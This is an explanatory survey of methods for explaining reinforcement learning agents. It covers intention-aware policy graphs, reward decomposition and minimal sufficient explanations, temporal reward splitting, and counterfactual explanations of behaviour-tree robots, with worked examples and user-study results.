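To answer "When do you dock?", the algorithm collects every node in which the robot docks. Suppose there are three: the dock is within reach, the battery is low and the bin is full; the dock is within reach and the battery is low, but the bin is not full; the dock is within reach and the bin is full, but the battery is not low. Listing them all would be accurate but tedious, and impractical with twenty predicates. Hayes and Shah instead use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from circuit design, to find a minimal logical formula that is true of these nodes and false of the others. Here it reduces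 nine facts to "the dock is within reach and the battery is low, or the dock is within reach and the bin is full". Each predicate has an English phrase, so a template can turn the formula into a sentence.

A user can also start from a condition and ask, "What do you do when your battery is low?" The algorithm finds the nodes in which the low-battery predicate holds, groups them by the action the robot takes, and describes each group. The answer might be that the cleaner docks if the dock is within reach and otherwise drives towards it.

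To answer "Why didn't you dock?", the algorithm searches for similar nodes in which the robot does dock, measuring similarity by how many predicates differ. It then describes how those nodes differ from the current one, for example that the robot docks when its battery is low and its battery was not low this time.

All three answers cite conditions, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues object that people seldom explain deliberate actions this way. A cook asked why a pot is on the hob says that pasta is for dinner, not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, though both are true. The researchers set out to get answers like the cook's, which give a purpose, from the same graph.

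### Desires and intentions

Their extension, the intention-aware policy graph, also requires the observer to list things the agent might be trying to do. They call each of these a *desire* and define it as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a region of states and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire there. For the vacuum cleaner, the desire to recharge could be the action of docking in any state where the battery is low and the charging port is close. The observer guesses the desires from watching the agent or knowing its task, then uses the graph to test the guesses.

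Two quantities give a first test. P(s ∈ S_d) is the share of time the agent spends in the region, and P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) is how often it takes the desired action once there. An agent is outside the region most of the time, however, and these numbers cannot explain what it is doing then. The researchers therefore extend the desire backwards through the graph. The *intention* to fulfil d from state s is the probability that the agent will get to the region and perform the action:

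I_d(s) = Σ P(a_d | last state of p) · P(p), summed over every path p from s to a state in S_d

P(p) is the product of the edge probabilities along the path. The sum excludes paths that fulfil the desire before their end, because including them would give the expected number of times the agent fulfils it, which can exceed 1. An agent can revisit states, so there may be infinitely many paths. The algorithm therefore starts from S_d, passes probability back to the preceding states and drops contributions below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

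In the vacuum cleaner's hall there is only one path to consider. The cleaner drives towards the dock with probability 0.8. If it does, it reaches the dock with probability 0.9. Suppose it then docks with probability 0.5, and that it can't try again if it fails to reach the dock or wanders off instead of docking. Its intention to recharge is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. If it could try again, each further route would add to the total.

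A user who reads "the cleaner intends to recharge" will probably not take it to mean a 36 per cent chance. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore add a *commitment threshold* C, between 0 and 1, and attribute an intention only where I_d(s) is at least C. They describe C as the user's level of scepticism. With C = 0.5, the cleaner has no attributed intention to recharge while it is in the hall but gains one when it reaches the dock.

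### Explaining one action

The graph can now answer three new questions. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose intention reaches the threshold. "Why do you take this action?" depends on whether the action is expected to raise one of those intentions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over the possible next states s′

For driving towards the dock, the expected increase in intention is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.09, so the action furthers recharging if the threshold is low enough for the intention to count. An action that lowers the expected intention can still make sense as a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the algorithm also reports the chance of an increase and how large the intention would then be. If no attributed intention explains the action, the method treats it as unintentional with respect to the listed desires.

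The answer to "How do you plan to do it?" is a path. The simpler of two algorithms moves at each step to the successor with the highest intention and lists the predicates that change. It assumes that everything goes well. The other algorithm samples random paths and separates those that reach the goal from those on which the intention falls below the threshold.

In *Overcooked*, the researchers hypothesised three desires: putting the first onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already has some, and delivering soup. They illustrate the questions with a state where the agent holds a dish in front of a finished pot. Its intention to deliver soup is 0.505, just above a threshold of 0.5, and interacting with the pot raises it by 0.08 on average. To deliver the soup, the agent would scoop it up, go right, go down and hand it over.

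A user who saw only the sentence "it intends to deliver soup" would not know that the agent delivers it only slightly more than half the time. The researchers examined the graph further and found that the partner was standing near the dishes and might have been about to fetch one, in which case the agent often gave up and left the delivery to its partner. In the 2024 version of the work, which used predicates that ignored the partner, the intention to deliver from a similar state was 0.82. The states may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests how much an attributed intention can depend on the predicates used.

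The graph is weakest on "why not" questions about actions that the agent rarely or never took. A user can ask for the reasons behind two actions and compare the answers, but if the log contains no case of the second action in that state, the graph has no data for calculating the second answer.

### How much behaviour the desires explain

Two measures summarise a graph and its list of desires at a given threshold. The researchers call the first *interpretability*. It is the share of time during which the agent has an attributed intention, so that a "why" question has some prospect of an answer. *Reliability* is the average probability that an attributed intention is fulfilled:

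interpretability = Σ P(s), reliability = Σ I_d(s) P(s) / Σ P(s), each summed over the states where I_d(s) ≥ C

If the vacuum cleaner spends 10 per cent of its time in states with an intention of 0.9, another 10 per cent in states with 0.6, and the rest in states below 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives an interpretability of 20 per cent and a reliability of 75 per cent. A threshold of 0.7 lowers interpretability to 10 per cent and raises reliability to 90 per cent. To score several desires together, the method uses the largest intention in each state.

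The researchers built the *Overcooked* graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. Their best result came from an agent on the right-hand side of the divided kitchen. At a threshold of 0.5, it had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 91 per cent. The graph also captured intermediate steps, such as filling the pot, even though the game rewards only deliveries.

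Other agents had much lower interpretability scores. In a small undivided kitchen, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they were apparently idle for most of the game. The left-hand agents in the divided kitchen never had one, because they could not reach the pots or the delivery point. They did necessary work by passing ingredients across the counter, but this task was not on the list of desires. A low score can therefore mean that the agent is idle, that something is blocking it, or that the observer's list of desires leaves out what it is doing.

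To tell these cases apart, the researchers plot each intention over the course of a game and inspect the stretches where none reaches the threshold or where a high one goes unfulfilled. In one game, an agent had no attributed intention from about step 200 to step 280, while both pots were full of soup and its partner had not passed it a dish. After step 300, it stood by the delivery point with soup in hand and kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter, a situation that never occurred in the data behind the graph. The researchers' explanation, that it had learned to keep the counter clear, is a guess, but the plot did lead them to a real fault in the agent.

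The reliability score can be misleading. It averages probabilities calculated from the graph instead of counting what happens in fresh games, so it inherits any error in the predicates. In the divided kitchen, the graph whose replacement agent lost all its points had nearly the same reliability and interpretability as the graph whose replacement played well. An agent that chose its actions at random also had high reliability, because in a few states almost any sequence of moves eventually fulfils one of the desires. In those states, the method attributes intentions to an agent that has none. The problem was detectable in the undivided kitchen because the agent spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in those states, which made its interpretability score very low.

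### Wanting and being able

Montese (2026) makes a related criticism of the formula in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. The formula multiplies the probability that the agent chooses an action, P(a | s), by the probability that the action leads to a given next state, P(s′ | s, a), so a user cannot tell whether an intention value is high because the agent favours the outcome or because the outcome is easy to reach.

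Two very different vacuum cleaners could have the same intention value of 0.36. The one described above has a clear route nine times out of ten but often chooses not to take it or not to dock at the end. Another might always head for the dock and plug in if it gets there, but find the door open only 36 per cent of the time. Most people would say that the second cleaner is trying to recharge and the first is half-hearted. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, and with a threshold of 0.5, neither counts as intending to recharge.

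Montese proposes to separate the two factors with a *potential intention*, the highest value the intention could take if the agent were free to choose every action until it fulfilled the desire. For the first cleaner, the 0.8 and the 0.5 both become 1, so the potential intention is 0.9. The actual value is 0.36, which is 0.64 short of certainty. The door accounts for 0.10 of that gap and the cleaner's own choices for 0.54. For the second cleaner, the potential intention is also 0.36, the same as the actual value, so no other choices would have given it a better chance of fulfilling the desire.

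This is work in progress, and Montese reports no experiments with it. The idea seems sound for the cases it addresses, but it relies on the same log. If the cleaner never tried the back corridor, the graph has no estimate of where the corridor leads, and the potential intention could be too low. The idea would also not explain the random agent, because in a state where every action leads to the goal, the actual and potential values are both high whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Comparing the agent's value with that of a random agent in the same state would help identify such cases.

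A gap between the two values does not show that the agent lacks the desire, either, because it may be putting another desire first. Montese is mainly interested in these priorities. She describes a self-driving car that starts to change lanes, then brakes hard when another car cuts in. The car was trying both to change lanes and to stay safe, and it put safety first when the two aims conflicted. She plans to map which intentions conflict, which help each other and which are independent.

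### The ladder of intentions

Questions about priorities belong to a different level from questions about single actions. The *ladder of intentions*, a framework that Gimenez-Abalos and others proposed and Montese summarises, orders these levels from the executed action up to the intentions of the agent's designer. Each level contains the causes of the one below. At every level, one can ask what the agent was aiming at and why it believed this would work.

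| Level of the question | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the cleaner turn left? | Its battery was low, and in that state its policy is to drive to the dock |
| Policy | Why does it drive to the dock in that state? | To recharge, which it usually manages by that route |
| Priorities | Why recharge before finishing the hall? | It puts avoiding a flat battery ahead of a clean floor |

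The original policy graphs answer questions in the first row, and intention-aware graphs answer those in the second. Montese is now working on the third. Gimenez-Abalos had earlier added questions about where beliefs come from, such as why an agent expected that going up would put the pot on its left. A policy graph's estimate can be traced to the observations behind it, but the agent may have formed its expectation from other experience, or may not represent one.

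The ladder helps identify which question a method answers, but a given agent may not have a part corresponding to each level. Agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals have such parts. A trained network, however, may go from image to action without anything that functions as a ranking of desires, in which case the upper levels describe a pattern in its behaviour.

### Applying the method to driving

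Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the approach to recordings of city traffic. They used 830 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, each about twenty seconds long at two frames per second. Eleven features describe each state, including the car's speed, its position in the lane, and whether there is a crosswalk, a stop sign or a pedestrian ahead. The dataset does not label the car's actions, so the researchers derived labels such as "brake" and "turn left" from the speed, acceleration and steering angle. Because people drove the recorded cars, the graph describes human driving.

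The desires are either safe or unsafe. Safe ones include keeping to the lane and braking or stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Unsafe ones include ignoring a stop sign and ignoring pedestrians. The researchers define ignoring pedestrians as driving at medium or high speed with a pedestrian ahead and doing anything other than braking. A regulator could use such definitions to search thousands of scenes for dangerous driving without access to the car's software.

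The definitions also depend on the observer's assumptions. The dataset's map does not give the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assume that every light is red. A car that correctly drives through on green therefore counts as failing to fulfil the desire to stop. One of the eleven features is the car's intended course at the next intersection, and the desire to turn left applies only in states where that feature is already "left", so finding an intention to turn left in those states adds little information. The pedestrian feature registers whether someone is in front of the car but not how far away. A driver who keeps a steady speed because the pedestrian is still far away would match the desire to ignore pedestrians, as would one who never noticed the pedestrian. The log shows that the car did not brake with a pedestrian ahead, but calling this a desire suggests a motive that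 the log does not contain.

### Reading desires into the agent

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to opaque agents is dangerous and that some agents may have no explicit intentions. They argue that people will attribute intentions anyway, usually after watching a few episodes, and that a hypothesis tested on thousands of steps is better than an anecdote. The test can reject a hypothesis. In another kitchen, one trained agent never entered a state in which it could have fulfilled any of the three desires, so the observer's hypothesis about it had no support.

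Passing the test establishes less. Suppose a doormat lies in front of the vacuum cleaner's dock. If an observer hypothesised that the cleaner desires to drive over the mat when its battery is low, they would find a high intention, because the cleaner crosses the mat every time it goes to recharge. The graph would then yield the explanation that the cleaner turns towards the dock to further its desire to cross the mat. The calculation would be correct, and only the observer's common sense would rule out this absurd explanation. Common sense is a fairly good filter for a household robot, but it helps much less with an agent that has learned an odd strategy, such as keeping a counter clear of onions.

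Moving the mat would separate the two hypotheses by showing whether the cleaner follows it or still goes to the dock. A graph built from a fixed log cannot include that experiment. As a step towards this, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that an explainer with access to the environment try the actions and states missing from the log and add the results to the graph.

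## Splitting expected reward into its sources

An observer using a policy graph has to guess what the agent is trying to achieve. The designer of a reinforcement learning agent already knows what the rewards were for, and the agent has often learned to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Reward decomposition splits this estimate into named sources, so a user can see what the agent expected to gain and lose by choosing one action over another.

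The estimate is the action value Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s. For the robot vacuum cleaner, it was 12.1 for docking and 11.4 for carrying on. Suppose the cleaner had kept a separate value for each source of reward:

| Action | Dust collected | Running flat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 12.6 | −0.5 | 12.1 |
| Carry on | 15.4 | −4.0 | 11.4 |
| Difference | −2.8 | +3.5 | +0.7 |

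The cleaner gives up 2.8 points from dust by docking, but it avoids 3.5 points of expected penalty. This explains why it recharged before finishing the hall, which is the question about priorities on the ladder of intentions.

In general, if the reward is a sum of types, R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), then for any policy π the action value is a sum as well:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ Q_c^π(s, a), summed over every reward type c

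Here Q_c^π counts only rewards of type c. The equation holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The parts do not depend on the order in which they are added, so they don't require the averaging over orders that Shapley values do. But every part must be calculated for the same future behaviour, the agent's own policy π.

### Learning the parts

During training, the agent receives a separate reward r_c for each type. After every step, it moves each estimate a little towards a target:

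Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

The step size α is between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the next action assumed in the update. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compares three methods that differ only in how they choose a′.

| Method | Assumed next action a′ | What Q_c estimates |
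|---|---|---|
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest total over all types | Reward of type c under the agent's best overall policy |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The action with the highest Q_c, chosen separately for each type | Reward of type c if the agent pursued only that type |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent really took next, including random exploration | Reward of type c under the policy used in training |

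Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning rather than to explain behaviour. Their network has one output, or head, for each type of reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum across heads. It achieved above-human scores in Ms. Pac-Man, but they note that the sum generally differs from the true optimal value. For the vacuum cleaner, the dust head's value would be calculated as if the cleaner went on vacuuming, and the battery head's as if it drove straight to the dock. The cleaner cannot do both, so the sum is too high.

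The parts of an explanation must describe the agent's own policy as well as add up correctly. In another version, van Seijen and colleagues trained every head to evaluate the same random policy. Those heads do add up to a true action value, and this version did best in a fruit-collecting task, but the values describe an agent that moves at random.

Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already identified the problem with separate heads in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They studied subagents that each report values for their own reward to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. The resulting behaviour was optimal if the subagents learned by SARSA, but suboptimal if each used ordinary Q-learning on its own reward.

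Juozapaitis and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. An HRA agent directly below a treasure worth 15 points should have moved up. Instead it moved right, hit a wall, and stayed there until the episode ended. Its treasure values were similar for all four actions, but the three actions that did not end the episode had extra value for gold. The gold head's values were based on going to the gold later, and the treasure head's values were based on stepping up to the treasure later. Since the agent stayed in the same cell, it made the same choice every time. Neural-network versions of drQ and decomposed SARSA learned the best route, and their component values almost matched the exact values, which the researchers could calculate because the world was small.

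The researchers also proved that drQ's parts converge to the correct values under the optimal policy if the agent stores them in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. The proof does not cover agents that use neural networks instead of a table.

An HRA agent chooses actions by adding up the values from its heads, so a chart of those values accurately shows the numbers behind its choice. However, the chart is an unreliable forecast of what the agent will collect. For example, a high value for gold can drive the agent's choice even if the agent never gets the gold.

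### Comparing two actions

The largest part of an action's value is not necessarily the reason for choosing it. Dust contributes 12.6 of the 12.1 points for docking (the battery takes 0.5 away), but the cleaner would collect even more dust by carrying on. To find the reasons for a choice, one has to compare it with an alternative. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of differences a *reward difference explanation*:

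Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂), for every reward type c

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. The list gets long when there are many types. The reward for one agent that played the video game Dota 2, for example, had more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. The researchers therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which consists of a set of advantages, MSX⁺, and a set of disadvantages, MSX⁻. The advantages come first:

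d = Σ |Δ_c|, summed over the types where Δ_c < 0

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than d

So d is the total disadvantage of the chosen action, and MSX⁺ contains just enough advantages to outweigh it. An algorithm can find this set by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds d. The second set answers the question of why all those advantages were needed:

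v = (sum of the differences in MSX⁺) − (smallest difference in MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than v

Suppose a delivery van takes the motorway instead of a country road, and the differences in expected reward are +4 for time, +3 for fuel, −5 for safety and −0.5 for comfort. The motorway's total expected reward is 1.5 higher.

1. The disadvantages total d = 5 + 0.5 = 5.5.
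2. Time alone gives 4, which is too little. Time and fuel give 7, so both belong to MSX⁺.
3. Without fuel, the weaker of the two, the remaining advantage is v = 7 − 3 = 4.
4. Safety alone exceeds this, since 5 is more than 4. MSX⁻ therefore contains safety, and comfort drops out.

A template could turn the result into "The van took the motorway because the expected savings in time and fuel together outweighed the greater safety risk." Leaving out safety would hide the largest single difference between the two roads. The sentence omits that the decision was fairly close, which a designer might want to add. The numbers are in units of reward, so +4 for time does not mean four minutes.

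If the chosen action is better or equal in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty. Strictly, their formula would return the largest advantage, because the sum has to exceed d and an empty set sums to zero. A program that writes sentences needs a separate rule for this case, such as writing "it was better in every respect". *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) traces minimal sufficient explanations to planning research from 2009 and extends them to agents that combine their components non-linearly.

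Developers can use these comparisons to find faults. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with separate rewards for landing safely, crashing, fuel, and several "shaping" terms that guide learning, such as a penalty for high speed. Near the landing site, the explanation for a successful agent's choice consisted of shaping terms for speed and distance to the pad, so the real objective hardly affected its decisions. An HRA agent crashed instead of firing its engine, and the differences showed that doing nothing had a better value for fuel, speed and stability. It also had large positive values for rewards that could only be negative. The researchers found that the training algorithm had produced small positive errors early on and then amplified them. These errors would probably not have been noticeable from the total value alone.

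### Can people use the parts?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each turn. The agent had six reward types, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one. There were four conditions:

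- The control group saw only the game and the score.
- The saliency group also saw maps of which parts of the input most affected the agent's values.
- The rewards group saw bars showing the value of each reward type for each action.
- The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

Participants predicted the agent's choice at each of 14 decision points, then saw the choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar effect from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

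The two explanations helped people notice different things. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed what the researchers call paranoia: the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned by SARSA, so its estimates reflected the random attacks on friendly units that it had made while exploring. After training, it appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option, so the bars accurately displayed estimates that were wrong about its future penalties.

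Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At one decision point, everyone in the rewards group was wrong, apparently because the bars did not show how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants complained about the amount of information, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A user who only wants to know what the agent will do next may be better off with less information.

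Saulières lists six studies that combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. A further study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), adds a policy summary, which shows the agent in a few selected situations. The summary method, HIGHLIGHTS, selects states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected reward, and the baseline was a random sample of states. Participants saw one of the two selections, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, for example speeding up or keeping to the right-hand lane.

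After screening, the study had 127 participants for a driving simulation and 159 for Pac-Man. Reward bars significantly improved their judgements in both. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to reward bars did not significantly improve judgements overall. It may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants with both explanations were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who saw reward bars with random states, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence is weak. Participants with reward bars did better than those with video summaries but were no more confident or satisfied.

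Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited reward bars too well, since the bars come close to showing the answer. In Pac-Man, the researchers had determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars display. The Pac-Man bars also showed values only for the action that the agent chose. A tall bar for eating pills could have been equally tall for every other action, in which case it would not explain the choice. Because these agents used HRA, the bars show what went into each choice but may exaggerate what the agents would later collect. The study gives good evidence that people can read an agent's preferences from a chart, but much less evidence about whether they understood particular decisions.

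### Explaining a robot's choice of object

Splitting the value of moving a robot arm left does not show which object the arm will pick up when several are on its left. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by making each action a complete operation, such as picking up whatever is at a given point in the camera image. A separate network for each reward type estimates a value for every point. As in drQ, these estimates all assume the same next action, the one with the highest total value across reward types.

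In one simulated task, the arm earned a shape reward for picking up cubes instead of bowls and a colour reward that depended on the colour's position in the rainbow. With the reward split this way, the arm made the best choice about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent under ordinary Q-learning, so splitting the reward did not appear to harm performance.

The researchers compare the selected object with the objects that score highest for each single property. A template fills in the property that made the difference, or ChatGPT receives the values with a description of the task and answers questions about them. In their printed example, the three candidates have these values:

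| Candidate | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected: blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A: another blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B: red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

When asked why the robot preferred the selected cube to B, ChatGPT answered that the selected cube's higher colour value outweighed B's higher shape value, which agrees with the table. The selected cube's shape value is also 0.09 higher than A's, but the prompt gives this difference as −0.09, which would make the selected cube worse than A in both colour and shape. Neither of the two printed answers depends on this error, but a question about A could have produced a false answer unless the model recalculated the difference.

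Even with the right sign, the template would produce the explanation that the robot chose one blue cube over another because of its shape. Both are cubes and earn the same reward for shape, so the difference must come from something else, such as an estimation error or what the robot expects to pick up afterwards. "Shape" names the reward that trained the network, but readers can easily mistake it for a property of the object.

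### Splitting by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the action value according to when the reward is expected to arrive:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + E[γR₁] + … + E[γ^(N−1) R_(N−1)] + E[everything later]

Each term is an expected value given state s and action a, and R₀ is the reward for the current step. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the chest is worth 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26, because the drone takes four steps before the step that collects it. The coins are worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner. Neither the two totals nor a split into coins and treasure would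 show this difference in timing.

To learn the terms, the network has one output for each future step up to a limit and one for all reward after that. The target for the first output is the reward just received. The target for each later output is the discounted value of the preceding output in the next state, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away then. For long tasks, one output can cover several steps.

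Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents in this way, and the retrained agents scored close to the originals. For one Space Invaders screen, the retrained agent predicted rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead with high confidence, but its predictions for the third and fourth rewards were spread over several steps. In Seaquest, the agent predicted an earlier reward for firing than for waiting, after which the two predictions converged. The choice therefore affected when the agent would score but had little effect on how much. All these charts describe the retrained agents, so a developer who used them to explain an original agent would be using the retrained one as a surrogate.

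Towers and colleagues suggest combining their split with named reward sources, which would show both what an agent expects and when. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo, Inam and colleagues, 2025) also explains single actions through the outcomes the agent expects at successive times.

### Where the method fails

Some rewards have no meaningful parts. If a chess program is rewarded only with one point for winning, its action value reflects its chances of winning and has no separate part for protecting the king. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method also normally requires the designer to know the parts before training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split a reward's program code into named components, but this works only if the code contains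 parts that can be separated.

When a reward can be divided, the designer chooses where, and this choice can change the explanation without changing the agent. Suppose the delivery van's designer had combined time and safety into one term called "journey quality". Its difference would be 4 − 5 = −1. The disadvantages would then total 1.5, and fuel alone would outweigh them. The explanation would become "The van took the motorway because the fuel savings outweighed a slightly worse journey." The total values and the van's choice would stay the same, but the user would no longer learn that the motorway was more dangerous. A term's name can also suggest that it covers more than it does. For example, a term called "safety" may count only collisions and ignore near misses.

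Inaccurate value estimates are hard to notice. Users ask why an agent did not do something else, so its estimates must be accurate even for actions it rarely takes, which requires trying those actions often enough in training. Some agents also do not choose actions directly from action values. In actor-critic agents, one network picks the action and another estimates values that help train the first. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends decomposition to these agents to help developers. The decomposed values can show what training encouraged, but they are weaker evidence of why the agent took a particular action, because the network that picked it may not match them.

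Reward values also do not show what the agent responded to in its surroundings. The vacuum cleaner's values can show that it expects its battery to run out if it carries on, but it might have inferred this from the battery reading or from fading daylight in the camera image. Anderson and colleagues used saliency maps to show what the agent responded to, but Lu and colleagues warn that these maps can mislead. In the game Breakout, a map seemed to show that an agent was aiming at a tunnel through the bricks. When researchers mirrored the nearby bricks, the saliency pattern around the tunnel disappeared.

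Lu and colleagues instead train a filter for each reward type along with the agent. Each filter should keep enough of the state to predict its reward, discard the rest, and overlap as little as possible with the other filters. If the agent predicts the battery penalty only from what that filter lets through, and the filter removes daylight, then daylight cannot have affected the prediction. This is a stronger basis for an explanation than a map drawn after training. However, it requires a specially trained agent, and when the researchers tested using the filters' output to choose actions, they supplied the separate rewards in advance.

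## Agents built from readable modules

Programmers divide the overall behaviour of many robots and game characters into named parts, rather than having the agents learn it. The agents run these parts directly, so an explanation can follow what they executed. Unlike an explanation based on a policy graph, it needs no surrogate, and nobody has to infer the agents' goals from outside. Two common designs of this kind are behaviour trees and belief–desire–intention agents.

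### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree arranges a robot's checks and actions in a hierarchy. At regular intervals, the control program sends a signal called a *tick* to the top node, which passes it down to its children from left to right. Each node that receives the tick returns success, failure or "running", which means that it has not finished. There are four basic types of node:

- A condition node checks a fact. It succeeds if the fact is true and fails otherwise.
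- An action node carries out a command.
- A sequence node ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed. It succeeds only if they all do.
- A fallback node ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that does not fail. It fails only if they all do.

One example is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. In the outline below, children that are side by side in the tree appear from top to bottom.

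```
Fallback: deliver or give up
    Sequence: deliver
        Condition: is the battery above 30 per cent?
        Fallback: get through the door
            Condition: is the door open?
            Action: press the door opener
        Action: drive to the desk
    Action: return to the depot
```

One evening the robot arrives with 60 per cent battery and finds the door closed. The tick passes through "deliver" to the battery check, which succeeds, and then to "get through the door". The door check fails, so the robot presses the opener, an action that returns "running" while the robot waits. Every new tick starts from the top, so the robot would give up the delivery if its battery fell below 30 per cent in the meantime. After ten seconds the door has not moved, and the action fails. Both ways of getting through the door have now failed, so the delivery sequence fails and the robot returns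 to the depot.

Three rules determine which nodes ran. A node's first child runs whenever the node does. A later child of a sequence runs only if the child before it succeeded, and a later child of a fallback runs only if the child before it failed.

Suppose the recipient asks, "Why did you press the door opener?" The opener comes second in a fallback, so it ran because the door check failed. The fallback comes second in a sequence, so it ran because the battery check succeeded. The answer is that the door was closed and the battery was high enough to continue.

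To answer "Why didn't you drive to the desk?", the program checks the preceding node, "get through the door". That node failed. It is a fallback, which fails only if all its children fail, so the program answers that the door was closed and pressing the opener did not open it.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes an earlier method that answers "Why are you doing this?" with the name of a node higher in the tree. For the opener, the answer could be "to get through the door", which is a purpose rather than a cause. The method cannot explain why the robot did not do something. Neither the purpose nor the three rules explain why the opener failed, or what would have had to be different for the parcel to arrive.

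### Searching for a change that matters

Love and colleagues answer such questions with a causal model, a graph whose arrows lead from causes to effects. A program builds part of the model from the tree. Every node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and action nodes get a third for the action they chose. The arrows between these variables follow the rules above.

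The designer has to supply the rest by listing, for each condition and action, the facts it reads, the facts it can change and the actions it can choose. The designer also describes how facts about the surroundings affect one another, for example that the building's door locks at 6 p.m. Since actions change facts, the graph contains separate variables for the same fact at successive moments, such as the battery level before and after a drive. This is the "temporal" part of the method, and it lets the graph show an early event as the cause of a much later one.

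The robot logs every change of fact and every node's result. When a user asks why one thing happened and not another, the program does the following:

1. It replays the log up to that moment to restore the value of every variable.
2. It keeps only the variables that could have affected the event, directly or through others.
3. It changes one variable at a time and recalculates everything downstream. Researchers write this as Do(X = x), which means forcing X to the value x whatever its usual causes are. To find out what a condition or action would have returned, the program can run that node's own code on the changed facts.
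4. It keeps every change that leads to the outcome the user had in mind. If no single change does, it tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a limit.

For "Why didn't you drive to the desk?", the successful changes would include an open door, an unlocked door and an earlier time. A template could turn the last one into "I did not drive to the desk because it was after 6 p.m. If it had been earlier, I would have." A fuller battery would have made no difference, so the explanation omits the battery. The user can then ask why the door was locked, and such questions can lead back through earlier ticks.

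The search often returns too many explanations. In a simulated memory exercise, where a robot shows people sequences to repeat, it found almost ten per question on average and 37 in the worst case. Many of these would be the same reason at different points in a causal chain, like "the door check failed" and "the door was closed". Searching combinations of variables can also take a lot of computation. The model for this exercise has 177 variables, which form 15,576 pairs, and each variable may have several values to try. Love and colleagues suggest filters, such as favouring changes that are likely to occur in practice.

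Any change the search returns will produce the desired outcome in the model, but the model may be wrong about the world. If the designer forgot that the opener depends on the lock, the search would still find that the opener failed but would never reach the lock or the time of day, so the answer would be true but incomplete. A false rule, such as one stating that rain jams the door, would be worse because the program might wrongly give rain as the cause.

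### Comparison with language models

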